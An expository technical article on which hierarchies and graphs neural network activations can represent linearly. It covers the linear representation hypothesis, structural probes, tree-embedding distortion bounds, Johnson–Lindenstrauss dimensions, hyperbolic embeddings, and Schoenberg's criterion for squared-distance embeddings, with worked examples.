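# Geometric Limits on Which Structured Concepts a Neural Network Can Represent Linearly

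## What does it mean for a network to represent a structure linearly?

A neural network processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or a piece of one). Each activation is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per number. Activations have 768 dimensions in the smaller version of BERT, an early language model from Google, and 1,024 in the larger. Much of the work on reading and changing neural networks assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this space.

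Some concepts, however, are structures. A taxonomy, a causal graph or a ranking consists of items and the relations between them, and a single direction, or even a few, may not be able to represent one. Mathematicians have studied since at least the 1930s which structures fit into Euclidean space, the space of ordinary straight-line distances in any number of dimensions. Their theorems apply to any set of points, including a network's activations. The theorems limit what a network could represent in a given geometric form, but we have to measure a trained network to find out what it does represent.

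In a small taxonomy, organism has two children, animal and plant, and animal has two children, bird and fish. We can assign each of the five items an activation, such as the one at the word itself, averaged over many sentences. "The network represents this taxonomy linearly" could mean that bird and fish score high along some "animal" direction while plant scores low. It could mean that the distances between the five points match the number of steps between the items in the tree. Or it could mean that the same displacement leads from every parent to its children. A network might meet one of these conditions but not the others.

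The differences matter because people build tools that depend on the answer. A linear probe is a weight vector *w* with a threshold *t*, which an experimenter fits to labelled examples so that the inner product *w·x* exceeds *t* when the activation *x* carries the concept. Steering adds a vector to a running model's activations to change its behaviour. An activation monitor is a probe that runs while people use the model and flags inputs or outputs of a given kind. If concepts are directions, the same vector can be used for both reading and steering, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. If the reading is *x·v*, then adding α*v* to the activation raises the reading by α‖*v*‖² for every input, where ‖*v*‖ is the length of *v*.

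### The hypothesis and its two forms

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts, or "features", as directions in activation space. The current wording goes back to Nelson Elhage and colleagues, whose *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) cites the best-known example: in some word embeddings, the vectors for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" give the vector for "queen". They also gave a reason to expect directions. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix before applying any non-linearity, so a single neuron in the next layer can detect a concept that lies along a direction.

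Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* that the usual wording covers two different claims. The weak form is that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, and the strong form is that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. The strong form has since become less plausible, partly because language models have been found to place items such as the days of the week on a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls a demanding version of it "almost certainly false" for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well over a useful range.

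The weak form, by contrast, is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues observe that a defender can answer any counterexample by saying that the feature is not one of the "some" the hypothesis covers. They counted 612 papers that used the hypothesis's name by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. In a sample they sorted by how each paper used the hypothesis, nearly forty papers assumed it to justify a linear method, eleven offered supporting examples, and six offered counterexamples, with some papers in more than one group. The findings of the papers that assume the hypothesis still stand as observations, but an experimenter who never tries a non-linear method cannot know whether it would have worked better.

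Whether a network appears to represent a structure linearly can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues describe an example in which Neel Nanda and co-workers fitted linear probes to a network that had learned to continue records of Othello games. Probes for black versus white pieces reached 62 to 75% accuracy, which looks like evidence against a linear representation. On the same boards, probes for "my piece" versus "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers.

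Lee and colleagues propose that anyone who claims a network represents a feature linearly should specify the model, layer, feature, data and tolerance for error. The claim holds if some linear map plus a constant predicts the feature from the activation with an average error below that tolerance. Whether the model uses the feature to produce its output is a separate claim, which only an intervention can test. For example, a probe for "animal" could be perfectly accurate and still detect information that the rest of the network does not use.

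"Linear" has more than one meaning. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that lie along one-dimensional directions from features that are linear in the mathematical sense, where the sum of two features' vectors represents both together and a longer vector represents a stronger feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish writing features linearly into an activation from being able to read them back out with a linear probe.

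### Five ways to read a structure

These definitions all apply to one activation at a time, but a taxonomy consists largely of relations between pairs of items. It helps to specify the possible readouts, which are the formulas an observer or a later layer uses to extract an answer. Below, *x* and *y* are the activations of two items, *w* and *z* are fixed vectors, and *B*, *L* and *R* are fixed matrices.

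| Readout | Formula | Use on the taxonomy | Algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no from one activation | *w·x* > *t* | Is this a kind of animal? | Linear in *x*, then a threshold |
| Number along a direction | *w·x* + *b* | How deep in the tree is this? | Linear in *x*, plus a constant |
| Distance after a linear map | ‖*B*(*x* − *y*)‖, or its square | How many steps apart are these? | The square is quadratic in the pair |
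| Fixed displacement | *x* + *z* ≈ *y* | Is *y* a child of *x*? | The difference is linear in the pair; the test of closeness is quadratic |
| Inner product after two maps | (*Lx*)·(*Ry*) > *t* | Does *x* lie above *y*? | Linear in each activation, quadratic in the pair |

Reading a feature's value from an activation is harder than reading whether the feature is present. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) calls a feature weakly linear if a hyperplane, a flat boundary, separates the activations that have it from those that do not. The stronger condition is that a linear function plus a constant returns the feature's value with small error on every input. Unlike weak linearity, this condition guarantees that features can be combined. Two neurons can read two such features, and a linear function plus a constant can then compute "both" and "at least one" from the neurons'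 outputs with small error.

The standard formula for distances comes from *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019), which tested whether language models encode the grammatical tree of a sentence. The probe learns a matrix *B* such that ‖*B*(*x* − *y*)‖² approximates the number of steps in the tree between two words with activations *x* and *y*. The matrix can discard whatever else the activations encode. Because a distance is the same in both directions, it cannot distinguish parent from child, so Hewitt and Manning fit a second readout in which the squared length ‖*Bx*‖² approximates a word's depth in the tree.

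The remaining two pair readouts can depend on the order of the items. Engineers developed both for knowledge graphs, which store facts such as "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta (2019) worked out which relations each can capture in *What relations are reliably embeddable in Euclidean space?* The displacement readout needs some tolerance. If every child sat at exactly its parent's position plus *z*, animal would coincide with plant, and bird with fish. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta therefore count *y* as related to *x* when *y* lies within a threshold distance of *x* + *z*. They also study a directed version of distance, which applies one map to the first item and another to the second.

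With *x* fixed at animal, the inner product (*Lx*)·(*Ry*) is the dot product of a constant vector with *y*, which is a linear probe for "lies below animal". An inner-product readout is therefore a family of linear probes, one for each item, that share the matrices *L* and *R*. A squared distance does not reduce to linear probes in this way. It expands to ‖*Bx*‖² − 2(*Bx*)·(*By*) + ‖*By*‖², and even with *x* fixed, the last term is quadratic in *y* unless all the mapped activations have the same length, which makes it constant. A single linear probe can therefore miss a structure that a distance readout recovers from the same activations.

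### Hop distance and distortion

The hop distance between two nodes of a graph is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. Bird and fish are two hops apart, by way of animal, and bird and plant are three hops apart. Hewitt notes in a companion post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, that hop distances determine the whole tree except for the direction of its edges. This is because two nodes share an edge exactly when their hop distance is one.

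An embedding assigns a point to each node. Its distortion is the largest factor by which it stretches any distance times the largest factor by which it shrinks any. Jiří Matoušek's textbook chapter *Embedding Finite Metric Spaces into Normed Spaces* gives the equivalent formal version: the distortion of an embedding *f* is the smallest *D* for which some scale *r* satisfies

*r·d*(*u*, *v*) ≤ ‖*f*(*u*) − *f*(*v*)‖ ≤ *D·r·d*(*u*, *v*)

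for every pair of nodes *u* and *v*, where *d* is the hop distance. The scale is free, so only proportions count, and *D* = 1 means that the embedding is exact up to scale.

For example, a three-node graph might connect animal to both bird and fish. If animal is at the origin, with bird one unit to the left and fish one unit to the right, the distances are 1, 1 and 2, as in the graph, so the distortion is 1. If bird and fish are instead at (1, 0) and (0, 1), each is still one unit from animal, but the distance between them is √2, about 1.41, instead of 2. No distance has grown and one has shrunk by a factor of √2, so the distortion is √2.

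The squared distances in the bent arrangement, though, are 1, 1 and 2, which match the graph exactly. Such a placement is called a squared-distance, or Pythagorean, embedding. The straight line has squared distances of 1, 1 and 4, a distortion of 2. Whether a set of activations "has the shape of the tree" can therefore depend on whether one squares the distances. Hewitt and Manning squared them because this consistently gave better results.

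### Dimension, margin and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Besides distortion, a theorem can bound the dimension an embedding needs or the margin it leaves. Margin is the gap between a readout and its threshold, relative to the size of the vectors. If activations have length 1 and a probe's score clears the threshold by 0.3, a little noise won't change the answer. A margin of 0.0001 still gives the correct answer in theory, but it is useless in a network whose activations vary with every change of context.

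A bound on dimension can mislead if it ignores the margin between related and unrelated pairs. Suppose we want to place the nodes of a graph so that neighbours, and only neighbours, lie within distance 1 of each other. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta cite a result by Kang and Müller that, in the lowest possible dimension, the coordinates sometimes need a number of digits that grows exponentially with the number of nodes. A network that stores its activations in 16 or 32 bits could not represent such a placement for a large graph. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta therefore include a margin δ in their distance readouts, so that related pairs must have a squared distance of at most *t*² and unrelated pairs one of at least *t*²(1 + δ).

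The main link between the three quantities is a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. Freksen (2021), in *An Introduction to Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms*, states it as follows. For any *n* points in a Euclidean space of any dimension, and any ε between 0 and 1, there is a map *f* into a space whose dimension *m* is proportional to ε⁻² log *n*, such that every pair of points *x* and *y* satisfies

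(1 − ε)‖*x* − *y*‖² ≤ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖*x* − *y*‖².

The formula for *m* does not include the original dimension, and *f* can be a rescaled random linear projection. The chance that such a projection changes the squared distance between a given pair of points by more than a fraction ε falls exponentially as *m* grows. There are fewer than *n*²/2 pairs among *n* points, so an *m* of order log *n* makes the chance of any failure smaller than one half. Some projection must therefore work for all pairs at once.

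A dimension of 24 ln *n* / (3ε² − 2ε³) is sufficient, and *Improving the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Rojo and Nguyen, 2010) reduces this by 13 to 30%. With ε = 0.2, the original formula gives about 2,130 dimensions for ten thousand points and about 3,190 for a million. Reducing ε has a much larger effect than adding points. At ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 7,900 dimensions for ten thousand points. *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma* (Jain, 2026) proves that the best possible dimension in the worst case, up to a constant factor, is the smallest of the original dimension, *n* − 1 and ε⁻² log(2 + ε²*n*). A linear map achieves this bound, and earlier lower bounds show that even non-linear maps can't improve on it by more than a constant factor.

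The projection also preserves inner products, though less well. Freksen shows that a linear *f* changes *x·y* by at most ε‖*x*‖‖*y*‖ if the set of points also includes their negatives. This bound depends on the lengths of the vectors, not on the size of their inner product, so the error can flip a yes-or-no readout that relies on a small inner product, but not one with a wide margin. Bhattacharjee and Dasgupta use the lemma to show that if a relation among *n* items has a distance readout with margin δ in any number of dimensions, it also has one with margin δ/2 in a number of dimensions proportional to δ⁻² log *n*. With this method, a relation with half the margin needs up to four times as many dimensions.

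The lemma applies only to points that already lie in Euclidean space. A taxonomy gives hop distances between its nodes but no coordinates. If every placement of the nodes in Euclidean space distorts those distances, regardless of the number of dimensions, a wider network will not remove the error.

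## Why do hierarchies fit squared distances but not plain distances?

The organism taxonomy already has this problem. In that tree, animal's neighbours are organism above it and bird and fish below. Each of the three is one hop from animal and two hops from the other two. In Euclidean space, two points that are both at distance 1 from animal can be 2 apart only if animal is halfway between them. Bird and fish must therefore both lie directly opposite organism, which puts them at the same point, although they should be 2 apart. Adding dimensions does not help, because the argument holds in any number of them.

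*Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif et al., 2019) uses this argument to show that a tree can be embedded with its plain distances intact only if it is a chain, in which no node has more than two neighbours. Any real taxonomy branches, so embedding it must distort some of these distances.

For a single parent the distortion is small, and we can compute it. Put the centre of a star at the origin and its *k* leaves at *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ. The squared distances between the leaves add up to

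Σ‖*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*‖² = *k* Σ‖*vᵢ*‖² − ‖Σ*vᵢ*‖² ≤ *k* Σ‖*vᵢ*‖²,

where the first sum runs over pairs. If the embedding has distortion *D* at scale *r*, each of the *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs is at least 2*r* apart and each leaf is at most *Dr* from the centre. So 2*k*(*k* − 1)*r*² ≤ *k*²*D*²*r*², and *D* is at least √(2(*k* − 1)/*k*). Leaves that point away from the centre as evenly as possible achieve this bound. Three leaves form an equilateral triangle with sides of √3 instead of 2, so the distortion is 2/√3, or about 1.15. With ten leaves it is 1.34, and with more it approaches √2, about 1.41. The angle between two leaves meanwhile falls from 120 degrees towards 90.

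### One perpendicular step per edge

When the steps along a path are perpendicular, their squared lengths add up by Pythagoras' theorem, just as hops do, so squared distances can match hop counts exactly. Coenen and colleagues use this to embed any tree. They put the root at the origin and give every edge its own unit vector, perpendicular to all the others. Each node is then the sum of the edge vectors on its path from the root. The organism tree has four edges, so this construction needs four coordinates.

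| Item | Edges on the path from the root | Position |
|---|---|---|
| organism | none | (0, 0, 0, 0) |
| animal | organism–animal | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| plant | organism–plant | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| bird | organism–animal, animal–bird | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| fish | organism–animal, animal–fish | (1, 0, 0, 1) |

Bird minus plant is (1, −1, 1, 0), which has squared length 3, and the two are three hops apart. Bird minus fish is (0, 0, 1, −1), which has squared length 2, and they are two hops apart. In any tree, subtracting one node from another cancels the edges that their paths from the root share and leaves one perpendicular unit step for each edge between them, so *m* hops give a squared distance of *m*. If the edges have different lengths, an edge of length *w* gets a vector of length √*w*.

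The first coordinate is 1 for animal, bird and fish and 0 for organism and plant, so it is a linear probe for "animal or a kind of animal". The coordinate for each other edge is a similar probe for the category below that edge.

A tree has only one exact squared-distance embedding, up to a shift, rotation or reflection, because the tree fixes the distance between every pair of points. If a network's activations followed the squared-distance rule exactly, each step from parent to child would have to be perpendicular to every other such step, even those in distant parts of the tree.

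If we measure plain distance between the same points, two nodes *m* hops apart in the tree are √*m* apart. The distortion is then the square root of the tree's longest hop distance. It is √3 for the organism tree and grows with depth.

### Why smaller powers fail

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked best in their probe and asked why. To answer this, Coenen and colleagues considered which powers *p* allow an embedding with ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)‖^*p* equal to the hop distance for every pair. In the star, every leaf must be one unit from the centre and 2^(1/*p*) from every other leaf. But among *k* unit vectors, at least one pair is no more than √(2*k*/(*k* − 1)) apart. This bound approaches √2 as *k* grows, so a star with enough leaves rules out any *p* below 2.

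At *p* = 1.5 the leaves must be 1.587 apart. Four unit vectors can be as much as 1.633 apart, so four children fit around a root, but five can be at most 1.581 apart, so five children do not fit. At *p* = 1.9 up to 27 children fit. For any power below 2, the required separation is greater than √2, while the largest possible separation falls towards √2 as children are added, so the number of children is always limited. At *p* = 2 the required separation is exactly √2, which is the distance between unit vectors at right angles, so any number of children fit if there are enough dimensions.

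The square is the smallest power that works for all trees, but every higher power works too. Isaac Schoenberg proved in 1937 that a distance with an embedding at one power also has one at every higher power. Coenen and colleagues know of no simple description of the shapes that trees take at powers above 2.

### How much distortion plain distance forces

A single star can be embedded with distortion at most √2, but a deep tree has forks at many scales, and their distortions accumulate. Bourgain (1986), in *The Metrical Interpretation of Superreflexivity in Banach Spaces*, proved that embedding a complete binary tree of depth *h* in Euclidean space of any dimension produces distortion of at least a constant times √(log *h*). The depth is roughly the logarithm of the number of nodes *n*, so the bound is of order √(log log *n*).

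Linial and Saks (2003), in *The Euclidean Distortion of Complete Binary Trees*, give a two-page proof that extends the star argument from single edges to longer paths. A fork consists of a node *u*, a node *v* some steps below it, and two nodes *w* and *w*′ on different branches below *v*, each as many steps from *v* as *v* is from *u*. If the embedding placed *v* exactly midway between *u* and *w*, and also between *u* and *w*′, then *w* and *w*′ would coincide. To keep them apart, it must bend at least one of the two paths at *v*. The size of a bend is ‖*f*(*u*) − 2*f*(*v*) + *f*(*w*)‖ divided by the number of hops from *u* to *w*.

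Linial and Saks prove that for a path of *h* steps, each no longer than 1, the squared bends at every position and every power-of-two scale add up to at most *h*. The sum has about *h* log *h* terms, so the average squared bend is at most about 1/log *h*. Some fork in the tree must therefore have both bends of order 1/√(log *h*), and its two tips are too close together by that factor.

Bourgain also showed that the bound is tight up to a constant factor, using an embedding that weights the edge vectors. For each node, the edge directly above it gets weight √1, the next edge up √2, and so on to the root. In a binary tree of depth 16, which has 131,071 nodes, two leaves on opposite sides of the root are 32 hops apart and 16.5 apart in the embedding. A single edge at the bottom has length 1.30. The embedded distance per hop is therefore about 2.5 times larger for the edge than for the two leaves.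 No two pairs of nodes in the tree differ by more, so the plain distortion is about 2.5, compared with √32, or 5.7, for the unweighted edge vectors. Matoušek (1999), in *On embedding trees into uniformly convex Banach spaces*, extended the upper bound to every tree with *n* nodes.

√(log log *n*) grows very slowly. With natural logarithms, it is 1.39 for a thousand nodes, 1.62 for a million and 1.82 for a trillion. With the constants in Linial and Saks's proof, the lower bound exceeds 1 only once the tree is 58 levels deep, with more than 10¹⁷ nodes. For the tree of depth 16, the star argument gives a lower bound of 1.15 and Bourgain's embedding gives an upper bound of 2.5.

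Some machine-learning papers give a much larger figure. *Robust large-margin learning in hyperbolic space* (Weber, Zaheer and colleagues, 2020) states that trees need distortion of order log *n* in Euclidean space of any dimension, which contradicts Matoušek's theorem. The mistake probably comes from a bound for arbitrary distances. Linial, Magen and Saks, in *Low distortion euclidean embeddings of trees*, note that order log *n* is enough for any *n* points and that some sets of points need that much, but they prove that trees need at most order log log *n*. Matoušek's bound for trees, of order √(log log *n*), is lower still. The graphs that do need log *n* are expanders, which have few edges per node but no bottlenecks. For 82,000 nodes, log *n* is 11.3 and √(log log *n*) is 1.56, so the wrong bound makes Euclidean space look far worse for hierarchies than it is.

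### What 82,000 concepts cost at width 4,096

The noun hierarchy of WordNet, a lexical database of English, has about 82,000 concepts. It is not quite a tree, since some concepts have two parents, but a tree of that size is a reasonable test case. The exact squared-distance embedding uses a perpendicular direction for each edge, and its shape is unique, so a tree of 82,000 concepts needs 81,999 dimensions. That is about twenty times as many as a model with 4,096-dimensional activations would have.

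An approximate embedding needs far fewer dimensions than an exact one. Coenen and colleagues suggest replacing the perpendicular vectors with random ones, which are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. If each edge vector in *d* dimensions has independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/*d*, the squared distance between two nodes *m* hops apart has mean *m* and standard deviation *m*√(2/*d*). (The paper prints a different standard deviation, apparently by mistake.) At *d* = 4,096, the typical error is 2.2%, and the largest error among the 3.4 billion pairs of concepts should be about 15%. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, applied to the exact embedding, guarantees that the largest error can be kept to 16%.

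These errors are relative, so they matter more for distant pairs. For a pair two hops apart, the estimated distance is typically off by 0.04 of a hop, and rounding gives the right answer even in the worst case. At 20 hops the typical error is 0.44 of a hop, so a readout would often give 19 or 21 instead.

A cleverer arrangement cannot use far fewer dimensions and still keep all the distances. *Embedding Finite Metric Spaces into Normed Spaces* includes a lower bound by Noga Alon for the origin and *n* perpendicular unit vectors, which form the squared-distance embedding of a star with *n* leaves. Keeping those distances to within a factor of 1 + ε takes at least on the order of log *n* / (ε² log(1/ε)) dimensions, close to what random vectors achieve.

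This width is also enough to represent plain distance approximately. If we project Bourgain's embedding of the 131,071-node tree into 4,096 dimensions, the lemma guarantees a distortion of at most about 3.

Even fewer dimensions are enough if the network only has to keep track of which nodes are neighbours. *A universal threshold for geometric embeddings of trees* (Altschuler, Dodos and colleagues, 2025) studies placements in which two nodes lie within distance 1 exactly when they share an edge. If the maximum number of neighbours per node is fixed, every large enough tree with *N* nodes has such a placement in 64 log *N* / log log *N* dimensions, and some trees need at least half of log *N* / log log *N*. The construction again adds up random edge vectors along the path from the root, with a little extra noise. For 82,000 nodes, the upper bound is about 300 dimensions, if the theorem already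 applies at that size. Random graphs and expanders need on the order of log *N* dimensions, even though a sparse random graph looks like a tree near any one node.

### Very few dimensions

Trees have a reputation for fitting badly in Euclidean space, mainly because two or three dimensions don't have enough volume. Suppose a star with *L* leaves is embedded in *d* dimensions with distortion *D*, scaled so that no distance shrinks. The leaves are then at least 2 apart, so balls of radius 1 around them do not overlap, and all the balls lie within *D* + 1 of the centre. Comparing volumes gives *L* ≤ (*D* + 1)^*d*, so *D* is at least *L*^(1/*d*) − 1.

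With 82,000 leaves, the distortion is at least 285 in the plane and 42 in three dimensions. In ten dimensions the bound drops to 2.1, and by seventeen it is below 1 and rules nothing out. Gupta (2000) proved in *Embedding tree metrics into low-dimensional Euclidean spaces* that stars are close to the worst case. Any tree with *L* leaves, even if its edges have different lengths, can be embedded in *d* dimensions with distortion of order *L*^(1/(*d* − 1)), up to logarithmic factors.

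*Capacity Bounds for Hyperbolic Neural Network Representations of Latent Tree Structures* (Kratsios, Hong and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2023) applies a bound of this kind to neural networks. It shows that an ordinary feed-forward network of any depth or width cannot map a tree with *L* > 2^*d* leaves into *d* dimensions with distortion below order *L*^(1/*d*). The bound therefore applies to a tree with 82,000 leaves in 16 dimensions but not in 17, and no taxonomy could have enough leaves for it to apply in 4,096.

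### Hyperbolic space and its precision cost

Hyperbolic space is a curved space in which volume grows exponentially with distance from a point, as the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. The Poincaré disk is a picture of the two-dimensional version. Its points lie inside a circle of radius 1, and the distance between *x* and *y* is

acosh(1 + 2‖*x* − *y*‖² / ((1 − ‖*x*‖²)(1 − ‖*y*‖²))).

The denominator shrinks near the edge of the disk, so distances there become very large. The shortest route between two points near the edge passes close to the centre, and its length is almost the sum of their distances from the centre. Similarly, the route between siblings in a tree goes through their parent. A star with any number of leaves therefore fits almost exactly in two dimensions, provided the leaves are close enough to the edge.

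Sala, De Sa and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, analyse a construction by Rik Sarkar that does this for whole trees. It puts the root at the centre and spaces its children evenly around a circle of hyperbolic radius τ. It then moves each child to the centre in turn with a reflection that preserves distances, spaces out that child's own children, and reflects everything back. If no node has more than *g* neighbours, the distortion is at most 1 + ε when

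τ = 2((1 + ε)/ε) log(2*g*/π).

On a WordNet graph with 74,374 nodes, the two-dimensional construction had a mean average precision of 0.989. This score is 1 if every node's neighbours in the graph are also its nearest points in the embedding. The best published result from earlier hyperbolic embeddings, which were fitted by gradient descent, was 0.87 with 200 dimensions. However, the score depends only on the ranking of neighbours, not on how accurate the longer distances are.

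The construction uses only two dimensions but needs high numerical precision. Points far from the centre lie extremely close to the edge of the disk, so representing a point at hyperbolic distance *d* from the centre takes about *d* bits. For the binary tree of depth 16 with ε = 0.1, τ is 14.2 and the leaves are more than 200 units from the root. Each coordinate then needs more than 200 bits, whereas a language model typically uses 16 or 32.

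Sala and colleagues prove that, for some trees, any hyperbolic embedding in the plane needs a number of bits that grows with the longest path divided by ε, times the logarithm of *g*. Additional dimensions reduce the bits needed when nodes have many children, but long paths still require many bits in the construction Sala and colleagues use. Hyperbolic space is therefore best suited to short hierarchies with many children per node.

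### Does Euclidean geometry make hierarchies harder to learn?

A good embedding might exist and still be hard to learn from. In *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning*, Rawal and Vishwanath (2026) study how many examples a learner needs to find a hidden path from the root to a leaf in a tree of depth *R* where every node has *m* children. Each example consists of a leaf, a depth and a noisy yes or no on whether the leaf takes the same branch as the hidden path at that depth. They prove that on the order of *mR* log *m* examples are enough with hyperbolic representations, and that no representation can improve on that order.

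Another volume argument applies to Euclidean representations. If all the leaves lie within a ball of radius *B* in *k* dimensions, some two leaves from different subtrees rooted halfway down the tree must be within about *B*·exp(−*R* log *m* / 2*k*) of each other. A classifier that separates them must change its output very steeply between the two points. Standard training methods penalise steep functions, and when steepness is limited, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the tree's depth.

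That exponential growth assumes that *k* stays fixed while the tree gets deeper. *R* log *m* is the logarithm of the number of leaves, which is 11.3 for a tree with 82,000 leaves. For that tree, the exponential multiplies the required steepness by 17 in two dimensions but by only 1.001 at width 4,096, which is too little to be an obstacle. Rawal and Vishwanath themselves cite an experiment in which Euclidean embeddings matched hyperbolic ones at around 50 dimensions.

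Their other theorem does apply at large widths, and in any geometry. It uses *N* − 1 independent contrasts for a tree with *N* leaves, each of which compares the leaves under different children of one node. Linear readouts from *k* features can capture, on average, at most a fraction *k*/(*N* − 1) of a contrast's squared length. With 4,096 features and 82,000 leaves, the limit is 5%. The proof covers only linear readouts, because a non-linear layer can produce outputs that no linear combination of the features can.

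Linear probes can be accurate even when the fraction is low. With the random edge vectors described earlier, in a tree of depth 16, one edge's vector can serve as a probe for the category below it. The score is close to 1 for leaves in the category and close to 0 for the rest, with noise that has a standard deviation of about 0.06. A threshold at 0.5 is eight standard deviations from either value, so the probe is almost never wrong. The fraction can still be low because the squared error adds up this noise over all 82,000 leaves, and for a category with ten leaves the total is far larger than the signal.

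## Which graphs fail even under squared distances?

Only one path connects any two nodes of a tree. Causal graphs often have several paths between two nodes, and then using one perpendicular step per edge no longer works, because the steps around a loop must add up to zero and perpendicular steps can't. Some graphs with loops still have exact squared-distance embeddings, and we can identify them with a theorem that Schoenberg published in 1935.

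### Schoenberg's inequality

Give every node *i* a weight *cᵢ*, positive or negative, so that the weights add up to zero. A distance *d* is of negative type if every such choice of weights satisfies

Σ *cᵢcⱼ d*(*i*, *j*) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over pairs of nodes. Schoenberg's theorem states that an exact squared-distance embedding exists if and only if the distance is of negative type.

For one half of the proof, we assume that *d*(*i*, *j*) = ‖*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*‖² for some points *xᵢ* and expand the squares. The ‖*xᵢ*‖² terms cancel because the weights add up to zero, and the sum becomes −‖Σ*cᵢxᵢ*‖², which is never positive. When the positive weights mark one group of nodes and the negative weights another, the inequality limits how far apart the nodes within each group can be, given the distances between the groups.

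For the other half, Matoušek (2013), in *Lecture notes on metric embeddings*, puts one node at the origin and calls it 0. The law of cosines then determines the inner product that any two other points must have:

*gᵢⱼ* = ½(*d*(0, *i*) + *d*(0, *j*) − *d*(*i*, *j*)).

Suppose the distance is of negative type. For any weights on the other nodes, we can choose node 0's weight so that the total is zero. Schoenberg's inequality then becomes Σ*cᵢcⱼgᵢⱼ* ≥ 0, summed over all *i* and *j* other than 0. A matrix with this property is called positive semidefinite and always factors as *B*ᵀ*B*. The columns of *B* are the points we want. A graph with *n* nodes that has an exact embedding therefore needs at most *n* − 1 dimensions.

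### Loops that fit

The simplest causal graph with a loop is a diamond, in which one cause acts on one effect through two intermediates. We can place its four nodes at the corners of a unit square, with the cause opposite the effect. The squared distances are then 1 along the sides and 2 along the diagonals, which match the hop distances. With weights 1, −1, 1, −1 around the square, Schoenberg's sum is 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, so the diamond only just passes.

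Plain distances between points cannot match the diamond's hop distances exactly. The same weights show that, for any four points, the squared diagonals add up to no more than the squared sides. In the diamond, the squared hop distances add up to 4 + 4 = 8 for the diagonals and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 for the sides. The diagonal sum is twice what the inequality allows, so the distortion is at least √2, which the unit square achieves.

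A cycle of twelve nodes, such as the months of the year, also has an exact squared-distance embedding. January is at the origin of a six-dimensional space. Each of the next six months changes one more coordinate from 0 to 1, so July is at (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The remaining months change the coordinates back to 0 in the same order. The squared distance between two months is the number of coordinates in which they differ, which equals the number of steps between them by the shorter route. The cycle needs all six dimensions because its first six steps are perpendicular to each other.

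If the same cycle is placed on a flat circle, as a regular twelve-sided polygon, opposite months are 3.86 times as far apart as neighbouring months, instead of 6 times, so the plain distortion is 1.55. No other placement, in any number of dimensions, has a lower plain distortion. To check this, we can average the squared distances of any placement over all twelve rotations of the cycle. The result is a mixture of circular patterns, and among these the ordinary circle has the largest ratio of opposite to neighbouring distances. Measured by squared distances, however, the circle has a distortion of 2.80, while the six-dimensional arrangement is exact.

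The diamond and the twelve-node cycle are both bipartite, meaning their nodes form two groups and every edge connects one group to the other. As Skrzypczyk (2026) notes in *Quadratic Embedding of Theta Graphs via Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, a bipartite graph has an exact squared-distance embedding only if its nodes can be placed at the corners of a cube of some dimension so that the hop distance between any two nodes equals the number of coordinates in which they differ. Each coordinate is then a yes-or-no feature that a linear probe can read. Cycles with an odd number of nodes are not bipartite, but they also pass Schoenberg's test. *On the Structure of Isometrically Embeddable Metric Spaces* (2018) shows that among trees and odd cycles, only chains and the triangle have exact embeddings under plain distance.

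The full cube shows how much squaring can help. Suppose *m* yes-or-no attributes describe each item, and an edge joins two items that differ in one attribute. If each attribute has its own perpendicular direction, squared distances equal hop distances. Matoušek proves that unsquared distances have a distortion of at least √*m*, which is 4 for sixteen attributes (65,536 combinations).

### Two causes with three shared effects

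Flu and COVID-19 both cause fever, cough and fatigue. Drawing an edge from each disease to each symptom gives the graph *K*₂,₃. The two diseases are two hops apart through any symptom, and any two symptoms are two hops apart through either disease.

If each disease has a weight of 3 and each symptom a weight of −2, the weights total zero. The pair of diseases contributes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 to Schoenberg's sum. The three pairs of symptoms contribute (−2) × (−2) × 2 = 8 each, or 24 in all, and the six edges contribute 3 × (−2) × 1 = −6 each, or −36 in all. The sum is 18 + 24 − 36 = 6, which is positive, so no exact squared-distance embedding exists in any number of dimensions.

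An exact embedding is possible with two symptoms but not with three. The two diseases would have to be √2 apart, as would every pair of symptoms, and each symptom would have to be one unit from both diseases. All the symptoms would then lie at distance √½ from the midpoint between the diseases, so two of them could be √2 apart only if they were on opposite sides of that midpoint. Two symptoms can be placed this way, which gives the diamond, but a third cannot be opposite both of them.

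The failure is small. We measure the distortion of squared distances in the same way as for plain distances, by scaling a placement so that every squared distance is between the hop distance and *D* times the hop distance. The squared distances must satisfy Schoenberg's inequality. Its positive terms total at least 18 + 24 = 42, and its negative terms total at most 36*D* in size, so *D* is at least 42/36 = 7/6.

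A double pyramid attains this bound:

| Node | Position |
|---|---|
| flu | (0, 0, 0.707) |
| COVID-19 | (0, 0, −0.707) |
| fever | (0.816, 0, 0) |
| cough | (−0.408, 0.707, 0) |
| fatigue | (−0.408, −0.707, 0) |

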